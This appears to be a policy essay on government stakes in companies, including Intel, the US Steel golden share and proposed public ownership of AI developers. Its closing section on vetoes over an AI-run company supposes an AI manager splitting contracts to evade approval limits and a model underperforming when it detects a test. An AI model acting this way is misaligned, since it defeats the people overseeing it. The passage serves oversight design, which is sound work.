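The US government has far more money at stake in the chip maker Intel, but much less formal say. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion. Much of that money was grants it had already promised Intel but not yet paid, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). The 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder. But Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) describes the stake as passive, with no board seat or right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

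That promise makes it harder for dissenting shareholders to outvote the board. If the government didn't vote, they would need just over half of the remaining votes to win. With the government's 9.9% on the board's side, they need about 55.5% of the remaining votes (50 / 90.1). LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls the result "corporate capture" because it strengthens the company's existing leaders without letting the state direct them.

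A government can also put pressure on a company without owning shares in it. About two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned no stake, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The chief executive kept his job and agreed to the deal.

### Proposals for AI companies

Klaassen reports that the US government had bought stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. None of the plans for taking stakes in the leading AI developers has yet become law, and the best-known offer from a developer is only a reported proposal.

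U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most far-reaching proposal. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that the public should have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each company. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations.

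The fund would receive every class of share in proportion. In the earlier example, founders held 20 shares with ten votes each and outside investors held 80 with one vote each. The company would issue the fund another 20 ten-vote shares and another 80 one-vote shares.

| Holder | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 200 (71%) | 200 (36%) |
| Outside investors | 80 (29%) | 80 (14%) |
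| Public fund | None | 280 (50%) |

The founders would lose their majority. If every shareholder voted, the fund's half of the votes would be enough to block a resolution but not to pass one. In practice some shareholders don't vote, and if the others cast only 80% of their votes, the fund would have 56% of the votes cast and could pass most resolutions alone. The bill doesn't explain how a company would divide a class that consists of one special share.

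A seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to elect as many directors as possible. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put those goals ahead of the company's profits without risking a shareholder lawsuit, a freedom appointed directors don't normally have.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

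OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. In April 2026 it proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed such a stake with the White House.

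The Trump administration has favoured voluntary deals. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that Trump was discussing stakes that would give the government a direct share of AI companies' gains. His former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the idea and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

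### Sharing the profits or gaining oversight

In the Lawfare analysis *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership would share out AI's gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The distinction is useful because a stake can do either without the other.

| Arrangement | Government's claim on profits | Government's say |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share in US Steel | Practically none | Veto over listed acts, one director |
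| Stake in Intel | 9.9% | Votes with the board on most matters |
| OpenAI's reported proposal | 5% | No reported governance rights |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and directors to match |

A 5% stake in OpenAI would bring money but hardly any influence, even if the shares carried votes, because the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or only about $150 for each American.

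The sums in Sanders's bill are far larger. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. But it bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. AI companies that spend their cash on chips pay little in dividends, so it is unclear where the money would come from in the early years.

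AI companies may have several reasons for offering the government a stake. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses other possible motives, such as winning Trump's favour or government contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. Outsiders cannot determine which motive matters most. But if a stake did shield the companies from regulation, the public would get a small share of the profits and lose some of the protection that regulation provides.

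### When the state profits from what it regulates

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that a government that owned much of an AI company would want the company's value to rise. The government would then have reasons to weaken regulation, tolerate the exploitation of workers and encourage the use of AI whether or not it was appropriate.

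One reply is that governments already profit from companies by taxing them. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits. If it also owned 5% of the shares, it would have a claim on 5% of the remaining 79%, for a total of about 25%. With half the shares, its total would be 60.5%.

Suppose a safety rule would cost an AI company $60 million in profit and prevent $100 million in public harm. Officials count only $30 million of that harm, because the rest would fall on foreigners or come after the next election.

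| Government's stake | What the rule costs the government | Do officials adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the tax | $12.6 million | Yes |
| 5% | $15 million | Yes |
| 50% | $36.3 million | No |

By this arithmetic, a small stake hardly changes the government's incentives, but a 50% stake changes them a lot. The arithmetic may understate the effect of a small stake, because a president can boast about a rising share price more easily than about tax receipts.

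Sanders and Schneier's main evidence is Norway. Its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, owns shares in many oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. Sanders and Schneier also argue that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. The fund's record is reasonable evidence that owning shares doesn't bring control, although the fund keeps its stakes small. The claim about dependence supports their argument less well, because the fund invests only abroad. Norway's government depends on oil mostly because it owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, has direct stakes in oil fields and taxes petroleum profits at 78%. Some of that dependence therefore comes from taxation, the remedy Sanders and Schneier recommend.

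They would tax the energy that data centres use. The government would at least not gain from higher profits, though it would gain from higher energy use. They also want governments to build public AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that is more open than the leading commercial models but much less capable. Customers who disliked a private company's conduct could then switch to a public model, but only if it was good enough for their work.

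American environmental enforcement provides better evidence of a conflict of interest. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public facilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Governments, mostly local ones, wholly owned the public facilities, so a partial stake could have a smaller effect.

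Governments can reduce the conflict of interest by keeping the owner and the regulator apart, as Norway did in 2004 when it split its petroleum safety authority from the agency that manages its oil resources. A golden share without a claim on profits would go further, since the government would not share in the profits from any harm it allowed. This is a good argument for using golden shares rather than large stakes when the aim is oversight.

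### Political misuse and concentrated power

Politicians may use a golden share for their own ends. US Steel's charter guards against one case by barring people linked to Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace US Steel's managers, from acting as the president's designee. But the charter doesn't stop a president from using the share to save a plant because it is in a state he needs to win.

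A government's power over a company also passes to the other party when it loses office. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, warned that the Trump administration's stakes in companies could give Democrats the control over boardrooms they have long wanted. Republicans could equally inherit a fund that Democrats created.

Sanders's bill tries to insulate the commissioners. They would serve five-year terms, could hold no stake in an AI company and could not work for one within five years of leaving. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the president would have to choose four of them from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from the House Speaker's lists. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write all the lists. The protection against dismissal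 may not last, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way.

Supporters reply that the alternative to a law is a series of private deals. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, argues that a tax paid in shares would be more accountable and transparent because Congress would have to enact it, and that conflict-of-interest rules would apply. The bill would also require the commission to publish its votes quarterly. These are advantages over the Intel deal, which gives outsiders much less to inspect. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also defend public stakes for their civic benefits.

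The state will not always be the cautious party. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow military uses that the company considered dangerous. If the government had held half the votes and half the board seats, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse. A veto alone would have been safer in that dispute, because it would not have let the government order the company to do anything. But a government with a veto could threaten to block a merger or a share sale unless the company gave in on an unrelated issue.

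American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also warns that AI companies might stop competing if one commission put directors with the same goals on all their boards. The bill forbids the commission to use its rights to coordinate competitors' conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban.

Some coordination between companies might be the main safety benefit of a common owner. An owner with half the votes at every company could ask them all to withdraw a dangerous product at once, so that none lost business to a rival. The bill would probably forbid the commission from doing this, because companies compete over what they release and when. Congress would have to make an exception for safety, which would also give a single commission more power over the whole industry.

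### Whether stakes deter investment

The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* argues that government ownership of important technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". "Reliably" is too strong, because Taiwan's government put up about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987 and still holds a stake, and TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A golden share also didn't stop Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, though the terms may have deterred other foreign buyers.

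How much a stake deters investment depends on its terms, and one clause in Sanders's bill could deter a lot of it. After the first transfer, a company would have to give the fund a free share for every new share it issued. Suppose the fund owns half of an AI developer, which needs $100 million for a project that will be worth $150 million.

1. New investors put in $100 million and receive shares worth $100 million.
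2. The fund receives the same number of shares for nothing, also worth $100 million.
3. The company has given away $200 million in shares for a project worth $150 million, so its existing shares lose $50 million in value.
4. Private investors own half of those existing shares and lose $25 million.

Private shareholders would therefore gain only from projects worth more than twice what they cost. If the company borrowed the $100 million instead, the project would add $50 million to its value and private shareholders would gain $25 million. AI developers that now raise large sums by selling shares would have a strong reason to borrow, and those that couldn't borrow enough would grow more slowly. People who want AI development to slow down may not object, but safety research funded by new shares would slow just as much. Congress could avoid the problem by taxing only existing shares.

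### A veto over an AI-run company

A veto stops a harmful decision only if the decision falls within the veto's wording, the holder learns of it in time, the holder objects and the company obeys. If each of these four conditions holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the veto stops only 41% of harmful decisions (0.8⁴).

Vetoes over mergers, relocations and sales of whole businesses should work about as well at an AI-run company as at US Steel. These moves require contracts, official filings and another party, so people outside the company find out about them. Outsiders might not find out about other decisions at an AI-run company. At Granite City, 800 workers knew about US Steel's plans in advance, and their union complained. If an AI manager stopped running a safety check, there might be nobody who knew about it and could complain.

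A golden share for an AI-run company would therefore need triggers that fit decisions about AI. One could limit the manager's authority:

> *The company must get the holder's written consent before its AI manager commits more than $10 million to one deal, or takes over a kind of decision that people now make.*

An AI manager could stay under the limit by splitting a $450 million commitment into fifty contracts of $9 million each. Adding together all contracts with related suppliers over a year would make that harder. The second half of the trigger could fail even if no one tried to evade it. People already rubber-stamp the decisions of Luna, the AI manager of the shop in San Francisco. If human managers gradually stopped thinking about what they signed, the AI would have taken over their decisions without any clear date on which it happened.

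A trigger for dangerous products could rely on outside tests:

> *The company must get the holder's written consent before it releases a model, or lets a copy leave its computers, if independent testers find that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.*

The testers might miss the ability, or the model might perform worse because it detected the test. The company could also improve an already released model in a dozen small steps and argue that none of them was a release. Or it could use the model only internally, to run the business, which would trigger nothing. Regular retesting would deal with the small steps, and the wording could cover internal use. The holder wouldn't need to notice copying to prevent it, because the company could encrypt the model so that copying it out required two keys, one of which the holder kept.

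The last trigger would protect people's ability to intervene:

> *The company must get the holder's written consent before anyone weakens people's ability to stop the AI manager or to read its records.*

This would catch someone who disabled the off switch or moved the records to a server that only the AI manager could edit. But people can lose the ability to stop a manager even if nobody weakens the safeguards. Suppose the last employees who know how to run the warehouses by hand retire. The off switch still works, but using it would shut down the business, so the directors would hesitate. An annual drill in which people ran the company for a day with the AI manager switched off could reveal this. If they couldn't run it, the holder would have a definite event to act on, though perhaps too late to fix the problem cheaply.

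All three triggers require consent in advance, as the US Steel share does. Belgium's minister could only object afterwards, within a fixed period, which interferes less with the company but suits slow decisions. Objecting afterwards is enough for a price change the company can reverse, but not for a model that strangers have already copied.

Requiring consent for too many decisions would fail in another way. If an AI manager made 50,000 decisions a day and only one in a thousand needed approval, the holder would still get 50 requests a day. Officials would probably start approving them without reading them, and the company could then say that the government had agreed to everything it did.
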